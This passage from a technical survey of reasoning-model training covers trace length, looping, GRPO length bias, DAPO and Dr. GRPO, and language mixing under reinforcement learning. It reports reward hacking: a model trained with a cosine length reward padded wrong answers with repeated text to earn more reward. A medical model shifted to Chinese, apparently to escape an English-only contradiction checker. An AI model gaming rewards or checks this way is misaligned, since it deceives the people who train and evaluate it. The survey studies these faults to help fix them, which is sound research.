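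Comparing traces for the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but not for differences between attempts. An early mistake can make a trace both wrong and long, because the model keeps running into contradictions. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failures of long traces. R1 may follow a wrong approach until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another. The extra checking causes the error only in the second case. The token limit can also lower accuracy among the longest traces by cutting some of them off before the final answer.

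Shortening the traces gives more direct evidence that much of their length is unnecessary. Marjanović and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning on GSM8K after a fixed number of tokens and had it answer from the unfinished trace. The traces averaged 1,388 tokens without a cutoff, and a cutoff could nearly halve the output without losing much accuracy. This test covered only grade-school problems, which seldom need a long search. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on shortened versions of its own responses and cut its output on MATH500 by 48.6% while maintaining accuracy. They report that their method also preserved performance on harder test sets, including the AIME. These results don't show that the extra length made the answers worse.

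In Chen and colleagues' training data, correct responses to the same question also varied in length. They sampled ten responses to each question and discarded the wrong ones. Among the rest, the shortest responses averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. The shorter responses were enough on those questions, though nobody could have known in advance which attempts could safely stop early.

Some of the extra length comes from the model rather than the problem. In the AIME tests by Pipis and colleagues, both OpenThinker3 students wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher even at high temperatures, where loops are rare. One would expect this if the students had learned the useful steps badly.

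### Finding the answer without settling on it

The Phi-4 reasoning models often keep announcing an answer they have already found. This can explain why they loop more on easy problems, since they find answers to those more often. Suppose a model finds an answer to 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and gets stuck half the time after finding it. If it also loops 30% of the time when it finds no answer, it will loop on 48% of the easy problems and 38% of the hard ones. These figures are illustrative, but they show how getting stuck after finding an answer can reverse the usual pattern of more looping on harder problems.

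Training can also teach a model an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes "answer thrashing", in which the model wavers between two answers. In one training transcript, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculates that the area of a triangle is 24, then writes 48. It comments that it keeps writing 48 by accident, corrects itself and writes 48 again. It then derives 24 once more and gives 48 as its final answer.

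The correct answer is 24, but the training data contained the wrong label, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with incorrect labels. It traced the answer 48 to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. This supports Anthropic's explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. Each new calculation gave the right result but did not determine what the model wrote next.

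Here the repetition is directly linked to RL, through a faulty reward rather than outcome rewards in general. If the reward applied to the whole response, as it does in GRPO, training would also have reinforced the wavering in any rollout that ended with 48. However, the internal analysis covers a single transcript, and Anthropic does not say how common answer thrashing was. It estimates that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of RL episodes, but that feature also appears in many long traces with no sign of distress, so the figure is not a rate of answer thrashing. Anthropic did not see such distressed wavering in ordinary pilot use and does not expect it to occur often outside training.

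## How reward design lengthens traces or keeps them short

A plain outcome reward does not penalize extra tokens. If one rollout reaches the right answer after 1,000 tokens and another after 30,000, both get the same reward and the same advantage in GRPO. Length affects the reward only indirectly. A longer attempt at a hard problem may be more likely to end in the right answer, in which case training reinforces long attempts. The token limit discourages excessive length, because a rollout that reaches the limit before it answers gets no accuracy reward.

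R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer under these conditions, and their length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the token limit. Part of the jump may have come from rollouts that the old limit would have cut off, since they could now continue and some would have reached an answer.

The choice of algorithm may also have contributed to longer traces. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and both usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy. PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, so it adds up over a response. A penalty of 0.00005 per token would total 0.05 over 1,000 tokens and 0.5 over 10,000. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this may limit response length. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead.

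RL with an outcome reward does not always lengthen traces. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already trained on a lot of mathematics. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the responses shortened, then lengthened again without exceeding their original length. Words like "wait" and "alternatively" did not become much more common. As the responses lengthened again, the model also moved closer to the base model, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the base model was pulling it back toward its earlier behavior. They suggest that the model was too small to develop long reasoning quickly, or had seen too many short solutions. The limit of 4,096 tokens also left little room for longer responses.

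Longer responses do not prove that RL has taught a model to reflect. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with RL to produce R1-Zero. The base model's responses already contained reflective phrases, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

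### Dividing the loss by length

Some of the growth in length can come from the algorithm rather than the reward. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, it then averages over the tokens in each rollout before averaging over the group:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

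Here $L_i$ is the length of rollout $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Apart from clipping, each token's weight is $A_i/L_i$.

Suppose a wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, divided equally among its tokens. The penalty per token is 0.001 if the rollout has 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 if it has 10,000. For right answers, the same division favours brevity, because a short rollout gets a larger boost per token than a long one. Training is therefore expected to make right answers shorter and wrong ones longer.

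An endless loop is an extreme case of a long wrong answer. In a rollout that loops until it reaches 32,768 tokens, each token's penalty is about 0.00003. A larger penalty on most of the repeated tokens would change the model little, because a token's training signal almost vanishes once its probability is close to 1. The tokens leading into the loop matter most, because the model could still have done something else at that point, but they get the same tiny penalty.

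Two other papers describe the same bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that training only on right answers should shorten responses, while training only on wrong ones should lengthen them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested a simpler method, fine-tuning a model on its own scored responses, and found that using both right and wrong responses led to longer outputs than using only right ones. This fits the account, although training on wrong answers could also add length in other ways.

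Liu and colleagues correct the bias by going back to the standard policy gradient, the formula for how to change a model to raise its expected reward. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,(R - B)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $q$ the question, $L$ the length of the response, $R$ the reward and $B$ a baseline. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, provided that it does not depend on the token the model chooses. Every token has the weight $R - B$, however long the response is. With the group's average reward as the baseline, this leads to an objective that Liu and colleagues call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right":

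$$J_{\text{Dr}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

In practice, the program divides by a constant, such as the token limit, which keeps the numbers manageable and treats all tokens alike.

Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Suppose one question has 1 right answer in 16 rollouts and another has 8. Measured by the sum of the absolute values of its advantages, the first question has 23% of the weight of the second in Dr. GRPO and 48% in GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, presents Dr. GRPO as a repair for both biases. But it also claims that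 very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true only for the rarer outcome. In GRPO, the first question's one right answer has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer has −0.26, compared with +1 and −1 for the evenly split question.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses lengthened under both while the reward was rising. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were also substantially shorter from the model trained with Dr. GRPO. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. The two algorithms differ in both the length division and the standard deviation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of either. They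 also measure length rather than loops.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective does not include this division. Earlier reports of responses growing under PPO may therefore reflect the same bias. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may also have affected R1-Zero, but this is less clear because the main objective in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each rollout as a whole and does not divide by its length.

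### Rollouts that reach the token limit

When a rollout reaches the length limit without an answer, the simplest choice is to count it as wrong. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that this makes the reward noisy, because the reasoning may have been sound but too long. DAPO is a modified version of GRPO that a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used to train the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

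The team first tried leaving rollouts that reached the length limit out of the loss. This stabilised training and raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. However, it also means the model is not penalised for looping until the limit, since it learns nothing from rollouts left out of the loss.

The team's other method, soft overlong punishment, adds a length term to the reward for the answer:

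$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$, the width of the penalty zone, is 4,096. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly. Since DAPO gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the total rewards are:

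| Length in tokens | Right answer | Wrong or missing answer |
|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

Even the longest correct answer earns more reward than the shortest wrong one, so despite the length penalty, the model never gains by giving up early when a longer trace would reach the correct answer. An endless loop also gets the lowest possible reward.

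DAPO also averages the loss over all tokens in the group, instead of averaging within each rollout first. The DAPO team noticed that very long rollouts often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that the original averaging did not penalise them enough. Soft punishment raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%, and the new averaging raised it to 42%. The team added these changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. The team values the new averaging mainly for making training more stable and the growth in length healthier, but did not measure how often rollouts looped.

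A length term can cause trouble when every rollout in a group gets the same accuracy reward. As *EFRame* (2025) points out, only the length term then separates the rollouts, so GRPO may reinforce a wrong answer just because it is short. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, and one of them also gets a length penalty of 0.1. After division by the standard deviation, the long rollout has an advantage of −1.73 and the other three have +0.58 each, the same values as if those three had been right. The division removes any difference in scale, so a small penalty has as much influence as correctness.

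DAPO avoids this problem by discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Dr. GRPO reduces it by dropping the division, which would make the advantages in this example only +0.025 and −0.075. EFRame used simple right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

Length terms in the reward can still improve accuracy. *RPO* (2026) describes a faster form of RL that optimises only part of each reasoning trace, and tests it on the 1.5B and 7B R1-Distill-Qwen models with three training runs per method. With a reward that accounted for response lengths within each group, RPO was more accurate on average than GRPO or DAPO. Without that reward, its accuracy sometimes fell. The training responses had at most 4,096 tokens, so the experiment does not show how the method would affect loops that run for tens of thousands of tokens.

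### Length rewards and repetition

Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them using PPO with only an outcome reward of 1 for each correct answer. Both models wrote increasingly long traces until they reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell, at some points close to zero, because many rollouts reached the limit before finishing. The team then turned to length rewards.

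The share of rollouts over the limit eventually levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues take this as a sign that the limit acts as a length penalty, although it took effect too late. Their training software, OpenRLHF, is one of the five implementations in which Liu and colleagues found the length bias, so the bias may have contributed to this growth. Nobody has repeated the experiment without the bias.

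To control the length, Yeo and colleagues designed a cosine reward with three properties:

- Right answers earn more than wrong ones.
- Short right answers earn more than long right ones.
- Long wrong answers lose less than short wrong ones.

The third property is meant to make the model think longer about problems it cannot yet solve. For a response of length $L$ below the limit $L_{\max}$, the reward follows half a cosine wave:

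$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward as the length approaches the limit, with separate values for right and wrong answers. A response that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty instead.

The cosine reward made trace length and accuracy much more stable, and the model did better on test problems. These results depended heavily on the reward's settings. Length increased sharply when right answers earned more for being longer. Traces also grew longer when the reward for a right answer was low relative to the reward for a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, because a model that gains little from a right answer should be more confident before it commits to one.

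With enough training, however, the model earned more reward on hard questions by repeating text to lengthen its traces rather than by learning to solve the problem. For example, if the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 to −0.5 as the trace gets longer, a wrong answer after a tenth of the available tokens earns about −0.99. Filling nine tenths of them with repeated text before giving the same answer raises the reward to about −0.51. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches.

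Yeo and colleagues countered this with an n-gram repetition penalty, which applies to tokens in sequences that the trace has already used. They found that it worked best on the repeated tokens themselves, rather than as a single deduction from the reward for the whole trace. To target it more precisely, they changed PPO's advantage formula to treat each kind of reward separately:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l}\sum_{m} \gamma_m^{\,l}\; r_{m,\,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

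The advantage of token $t$ is the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it, minus $V(s_t)$, an estimate of the reward still to come. Each reward $r_m$ that comes $l$ tokens later is multiplied by $\gamma_m^{\,l}$, so the discount factor $\gamma_m$ determines how far back a reward's effect reaches. If $\gamma_m$ is 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 tokens later for almost nothing. The repetition penalty then mainly affects the text just before the repetition and has little effect on earlier reasoning.

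The reward for the answer needs a higher discount factor, because useful steps can come long before the answer. When Yeo and colleagues set this factor too low, the model abandoned approaches that did not lead quickly to an answer, and its accuracy fell.

The run with the repetition penalty produced shorter traces and did better on the test problems than the run without it. However, the penalty did not remove the incentive to write longer traces. When training accuracy was low, the larger share of wrong answers made the cosine reward favour length more strongly, so the model repeated itself more and a stronger penalty was necessary.

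### Evidence on whether RL causes loops

In the cosine reward experiment, RL taught a model to repeat itself because long failures earned a higher reward than short ones. Plain outcome rewards have no length term, and the evidence on their effect is more mixed.

In the Phi-4 pair, the looping rate with greedy decoding was 43% for the model before RL and 45% for the model after it. The RL-trained version looped more under all five strict definitions of a loop that Pipis and colleagues tried, but never by more than three percentage points. All five definitions were applied to the same responses, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Pipis and colleagues describe the RL as light tuning, so the result cannot show what thousands of RL steps would do.

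QwQ-32B, which went through extensive RL, looped in 4% of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 37% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model of the same size that learned from R1's traces without any RL of its own. A model can therefore go through extensive RL and still rarely loop. RL might even reduce looping, since the model trains on its own text and loses reward when a loop prevents it from answering. But the two models also learned from different data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

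Repetition occurs during long RL runs. When DeepSeek selected responses from R1-Zero to build training data for R1, it kept only those with correct answers and screened them for repetition. R1-Zero generated them at temperature 1, so low-temperature decoding does not explain the screening. *DeepSeek-R1* does not report how many responses failed the screening or whether the repetition would have counted as a loop.

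The repeated words reported in *DAPO* may be a different fault from the loops that appear under greedy decoding. *DAPO* associates them with excessively high entropy, when the model samples from too many unlikely tokens, but entropy is close to zero in a verbatim loop. A change that makes rollouts more orderly during training could therefore leave the greedy looping rate unchanged. A better test would measure that rate at several points in one long RL run, then repeat the run with a different loss or length reward.

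## How reinforcement learning produces language mixing

Researchers can track the language of a model's traces during training more easily than its looping rate, because a program can count the words in each language at every step. They have done this for several models, so they know more about how RL affects language than about how it affects looping.

OpenAI's o1 was an early case. According to the German news article *OpenAI-Modell “denkt” chinesisch, keiner weiß warum* in futurezone, a user saw the model start to reason in Chinese in a conversation that contained no Chinese. It switched to French in another conversation, about finding a song. OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared. Outsiders suggested that o1 was trained on a lot of Chinese data, or that it used whichever language was most efficient for each step. They could not test either idea properly because the full traces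 were hidden.

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on language, which explains why RL would not remove the mixing, but not why RL would increase it. DeepSeek also saw mixing while training R1, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

### How often models switch

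Li and colleagues measured mixing with a program that detects switches between Chinese and English. It first removes formulas, digits and Greek letters. It then finds runs of Chinese characters and runs of Latin letters, ignoring single letters, function names like "sin" and short strings of capitals, which usually label points in a diagram. Each change between a Chinese run and a Latin run counts as a switch, so a single English word in the middle of a Chinese sentence counts as two switches.

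They gave ten models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and in English, with greedy decoding. The table shows the results for the Chinese version and omits DeepSeek-V3-Base, which often rambled off topic and failed to stop.

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches | Share of text in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 668 | 1.42% |
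| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 8.8% | 0.36 | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RL | 77.4% | 7.22 | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 29.2% | 6.20 | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | 8.4% | 0.39 | 3,575 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | 27.1% | 4.39 | 688 | 0.38% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled from R1 | 23.6% | 2.46 | 1,129 | 0.31% |
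| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distilled from R1 | 21.2% | 1.94 | 1,292 | 0.24% |

On the English version, none of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of problems. In one case, QwQ-32B-Preview converts an imaginary currency in English, writes in Chinese that "the consistent result is" 6 Trinkets, and then finishes in English.

Li and colleagues interpret the table as showing how language mixing changes over the stages of training. A base model learns some mixing from web text. Instruction tuning suppresses it, because the example responses are mostly in one language and human raters prefer responses in one language. RL with an outcome reward doesn't restrict the language of the trace, so mixing returns.

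The comparison with the base model is less clear. QwQ-32B switches languages in twice as many problems as Qwen2.5-32B, but it also writes much longer traces, and the distance between switches is similar (586 tokens against 668). The longer traces could therefore explain most of the difference. QwQ-32B-Preview, however, switches about three times as often per token as the base model. The distilled models also mix languages, although they were not trained with RL themselves. They may have learned this from R1's traces or kept it from their base models.

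R1-Zero switched languages in only 10.9% of the problems, compared with 27.1% for R1. This is surprising because DeepSeek added a language reward to R1 in response to R1-Zero's language mixing. Li and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding is responsible, since it seldom produces a foreign word if the model only sometimes gives one a high probability.

Which model mixes languages more also depends on the measure. English made up 0.82% of R1-Zero's text and 0.38% of R1's, but in traces with any switching, R1-Zero switched about twice and R1 about 16 times. R1-Zero may therefore have written fewer but longer English passages. It may also have answered some Chinese problems entirely in English, which would add English text without adding a switch.

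### What the switches look like

In QwQ-32B-Preview's responses, Li and colleagues found four main patterns:

- **Single words or phrases.** An example is "undefined" in the Chinese trace about polar coordinates. The English word is one token, while each of the two Chinese equivalents takes two, and one of them can also mean "meaningless".
- **Technical terms.** In a Chinese trace, the model remembers that there is a "Pythagorean identity" it could use.
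- **Fixed formats.** The model writes "wait a minute" in English before checking a conclusion in Chinese, or puts the English heading "Final Answer" above its result.
- **Complete switches.** After writing in Chinese that it may need to simplify further, the model continues in English with "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" and stays in English.

A Chinese trace counts as mixed in the 77.4% figure even if its only English is a fixed heading at the end. English made up only about 4% of the text in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese problems, so most of them contained little English. Switches were slightly more frequent per token in longer responses, which the model tended to write for harder problems.

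### How an outcome reward can favour a language

GRPO can shift a model toward the language in which it succeeds more often, even though the reward ignores language. Suppose a model gets a problem in Ukrainian and writes eight rollouts, four in Ukrainian and four in English. One of the Ukrainian rollouts and three of the English ones are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1.

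| Language | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| English | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The update also makes the correct Ukrainian rollout more probable, but on balance it moves the model toward English, so the next group will probably contain more English rollouts.

The same calculation works for other proportions. Let $G$ be the number of rollouts, $s$ the share of them in English, $a$ the success rate in English and $b$ the success rate in Ukrainian. The mean reward is then $m = sa + (1-s)b$, and if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the English advantages add up to

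$$\sum_{\text{English}} A_i = \frac{Gs\,(a-m)}{\sigma} = \frac{G\,s(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

If English rollouts succeed 75% of the time and Ukrainian ones 25%, the sum is 2 when half of the rollouts are in English, about 0.9 when one in eight is, and zero when none are. The shift therefore starts slowly, speeds up as English becomes common, and slows down again when little Ukrainian is left. It cannot start unless the model sometimes writes English on its own. A larger gap between the two success rates makes the shift stronger.

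The argument also applies to mixing within a trace if traces with foreign words are more often correct. Li and colleagues believe they are, and tested this on checkpoints from one model's RL training. The model started as R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and was trained with GRPO, using a small set of added weights. The table shows how often its responses to English MATH500 problems mixed languages, and the average scores of mixed and single-language responses.

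| RL step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

The increase in mixing is large, but the evidence for its cause has gaps. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each version of the model produced only about 64 responses. Li and colleagues say that mixed responses consistently scored higher, but these responses scored lower at step 1,200. The "group average" used in the published comparisons also matches the average over all responses at that step. If those responses answered different problems, mixed ones may have scored higher partly because they occurred on easier problems. That difference would not affect GRPO, which compares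 only attempts at the same problem. The starting rate of 25% is also unexpected, because the two larger R1 distillations never switched languages on English problems in the main test.

### Language drift during training

Counting switches can miss a complete change of language, because a model that answers a Japanese question entirely in English never switches within the trace. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this kind of change "cross-lingual collapse" and measures it by the target-word ratio. A program removes the formulas, classifies each remaining word by its script and divides the number of target-language words by the total. It treats all words in Latin letters as English, which works because none of the five languages in the study uses the Latin alphabet.

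The researchers translated GSM8K into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and used GRPO to train three small models on each translation separately. The clearest example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on Ukrainian. Its accuracy on Ukrainian test problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of its words that were in Ukrainian fell to 0.3%. Most of the change happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy and the English share of its correct rollouts both rose sharply. The model got one problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100, then solved it in English at step 200.

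Two tables in the study give different figures for how far the ratio fell, which imply a starting value of either 82.9% or 97.9%. The lower value is more plausible because English already made up about 16% of the words before training.

Llama kept its other languages, and the third model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, lost only Thai. The values before training in this table are calculated from the published changes.

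| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | English words before | Target-word ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama, Japanese | 56.0% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama, Korean | 46.8% | 61.3% | 7.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 62.1% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 92.9% |
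| Qwen, Japanese | 35.6% | 43.1% | 1.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen, Korean | 38.7% | 42.2% | 1.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, whose training data was mostly English, drifted away from the target language in all five languages tested. The share of its words in the target language fell to between 0.3% and 14.3%, while its accuracy rose by 27 to 45 points. Size alone does not prevent this drift, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also drifted on Chinese and Korean, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept more than 90% of its words in the target language for both.

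*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* concludes that drift is worst in languages with little pretraining data. That fits Chinese and Japanese, which Llama and Qwen both kept using, but it does not explain why Llama switched away from Ukrainian and not Thai, while Qwen did the opposite. Accuracy can also rise without a switch to English. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai, almost as much as in Ukrainian, and still wrote mostly in Thai.

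The amount of English each model used before training fits the results better. For both models, the language that collapsed was the one in which the model already used the most English. Qwen's accuracy was about 39 points higher in English than in Ukrainian, but it wrote almost no English when asked in Ukrainian, so RL had little to reinforce. When asked in Chinese, it used nearly as much English as in Thai, but its accuracy gap was only 12 points, compared with 37 for Thai. The formula for the advantages predicts this pattern. However, the pattern was identified after the fact in a few training runs, and the English words include headings and technical terms as well as whole English traces.

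Experiments that changed the training support the same explanation. When the researchers made sampling less random during Llama's Ukrainian training, which should make English rollouts rarer, the model kept most of its Ukrainian. Adding harder problems had the opposite effect. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K problems, Qwen's target-word ratio was 94.0% on GSM8K and 86.5% on MATH500. When the training data also included harder problems from another collection, SimpleRL-Zoo, the ratios were 14.5% and 2.1%. Accuracy was higher with the harder problems, at 47.5% instead of 43.1% on GSM8K and 46.7% instead of 27.1% on MATH500. The researchers suggest that hard problems increase the advantage of reasoning in English, but part of the accuracy gain on MATH500 may come from practising on harder mathematics.

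The harder problems are not enough by themselves to cause drift. After supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same mix of problems, Qwen kept 96.8% of its words in Korean. This is weaker evidence that RL causes the drift than it may seem, because the fine-tuned model had Korean text to imitate, while the RL-trained model could use any language.

The drift also carried over to questions outside mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, the Qwen model trained with the harder problems wrote only 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on GSM8K alone, though it was slightly more accurate (33.4% against 31.5%). Reasoning models distilled from a teacher can drift too. Further GRPO training on Korean GSM8K steeply lowered the target-word ratio of an R1-Distill-Qwen model.

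The researchers gave the 7B OLMo model the same GSM8K problems in English and Chinese, before and after its Chinese training, to find out where the higher accuracy came from. The share it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. They conclude that the model had learned to use its English reasoning on Chinese prompts. The better evidence for this is in the traces, where nearly all the words were English. The researchers also point out that, after training, the model could solve in English 95.7% of the problems it could solve in Chinese, but this adds little because the share was already about 94% before training.

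Training on several languages at once had mixed results. Adding Korean problems to Llama's Ukrainian training left the target-word ratio on Ukrainian problems at zero. Adding Chinese and English problems as well raised the ratio to 79.6%, but accuracy fell to 63.5%. The higher ratio seems to conflict with DeepSeek's observation that prompts in several languages made mixing more common. The two findings may concern different faults, since a model can mostly keep to the prompt's language and still insert foreign words. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also reports such words in traces that had not collapsed. In one, the model explains a lemon tree's costs and income in Korean under English headings such as "Annual Revenue".

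*LANG* (2026), a study of multilingual reasoning, reports the same tradeoff in Qwen models, which became more accurate but less consistent in their language when trained without an explicit language constraint. *x1* (2026) also distinguishes language mixing within a trace from a change in the language of the whole trace.

### When Chinese earns the higher reward

English usually dominates in these experiments because the models reason best in it. If another language led to more reward, GRPO should favour that language instead.

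*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) created this situation deliberately. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 examples built from easy science questions, half with English reasoning and half with Chinese. They divided the questions into two groups and trained the model, when it reasoned in Chinese, to refuse the first group and answer the second.

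The researchers then trained the model with RL on only the second group for 200 steps. The reward depended on the answer, not on the language, but the model shifted toward reasoning in Chinese. Its performance improved on the second group but collapsed on the first, where it now also reasoned in Chinese and therefore refused to answer. Because the researchers had built the link between language and success into the model, the experiment does not show how often such links arise naturally. But it isolates the mechanism better than a comparison of released models, because the researchers knew in advance which language would earn more reward.

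A similar shift happened by accident in a medical question-answering system. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 model that gave 64.4% of its answers in Chinese after RL, although all its training data was in English. Its reward depended partly on a separate program that checked English text for contradictions. According to the paper, Chinese answers could still earn credit for matching the reference answer but were less likely to fail the check. The drift stopped when the researchers told the model to respond in English and trained it again. This result concerns final answers rather than reasoning traces, but it shows that a flawed reward can favour a language even if the model does not reason better in it.

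### Mixing in newer models

Models still mixed languages in 2026. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models, using prompts in 18 languages and tasks from seven datasets. Many of the traces mixed languages even though each prompt used only one. This seldom happened with English prompts. For most other prompt languages, the mixed traces were mainly in English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai they were often mainly in Chinese.

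The languages in these traces need not be closely related. Arabic, Hindi and Thai have little in common with Chinese, so the pattern may reflect training more than similarity between the languages. The models also often switched for a practical reason, either to quote part of the question in its original language or to translate it into one with more training data. A model that quotes the question in this way has not necessarily failed to select the right language.

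Lin and Jurgens contrast their findings with those of Winata and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that traces were consistently in English even when the prompts were mostly in other languages. The prompts may explain much of the difference, because Winata and colleagues used artificially mixed prompts, while Lin and Jurgens used prompts in a single language. The two studies also tested different models, and neither separates the effects of RL from those of other training stages.

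Developers still try to control language mixing during RL. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a penalty for responses that contain non-English tokens, including in the reasoning trace, when the prompt is in English. Rewarding the right language does not always prevent mixing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that a model trained with a simple language detector still often put Chinese and English words into its traces, while using enough of the target language to pass the check.

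## Cold-start supervised data

Developers can also address these problems before RL begins by choosing the text that the model first learns to imitate. For R1, DeepSeek used cold-start data, a small set of long, readable reasoning traces. It did so mainly for product reasons, having found that users like traces that read like someone thinking aloud, in the first person and in one language. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should, because it comes largely from DeepSeek's design choices and does not indicate human-like intelligence.

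### How DeepSeek made the data

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a procedure that alternates between programs, people and language models:

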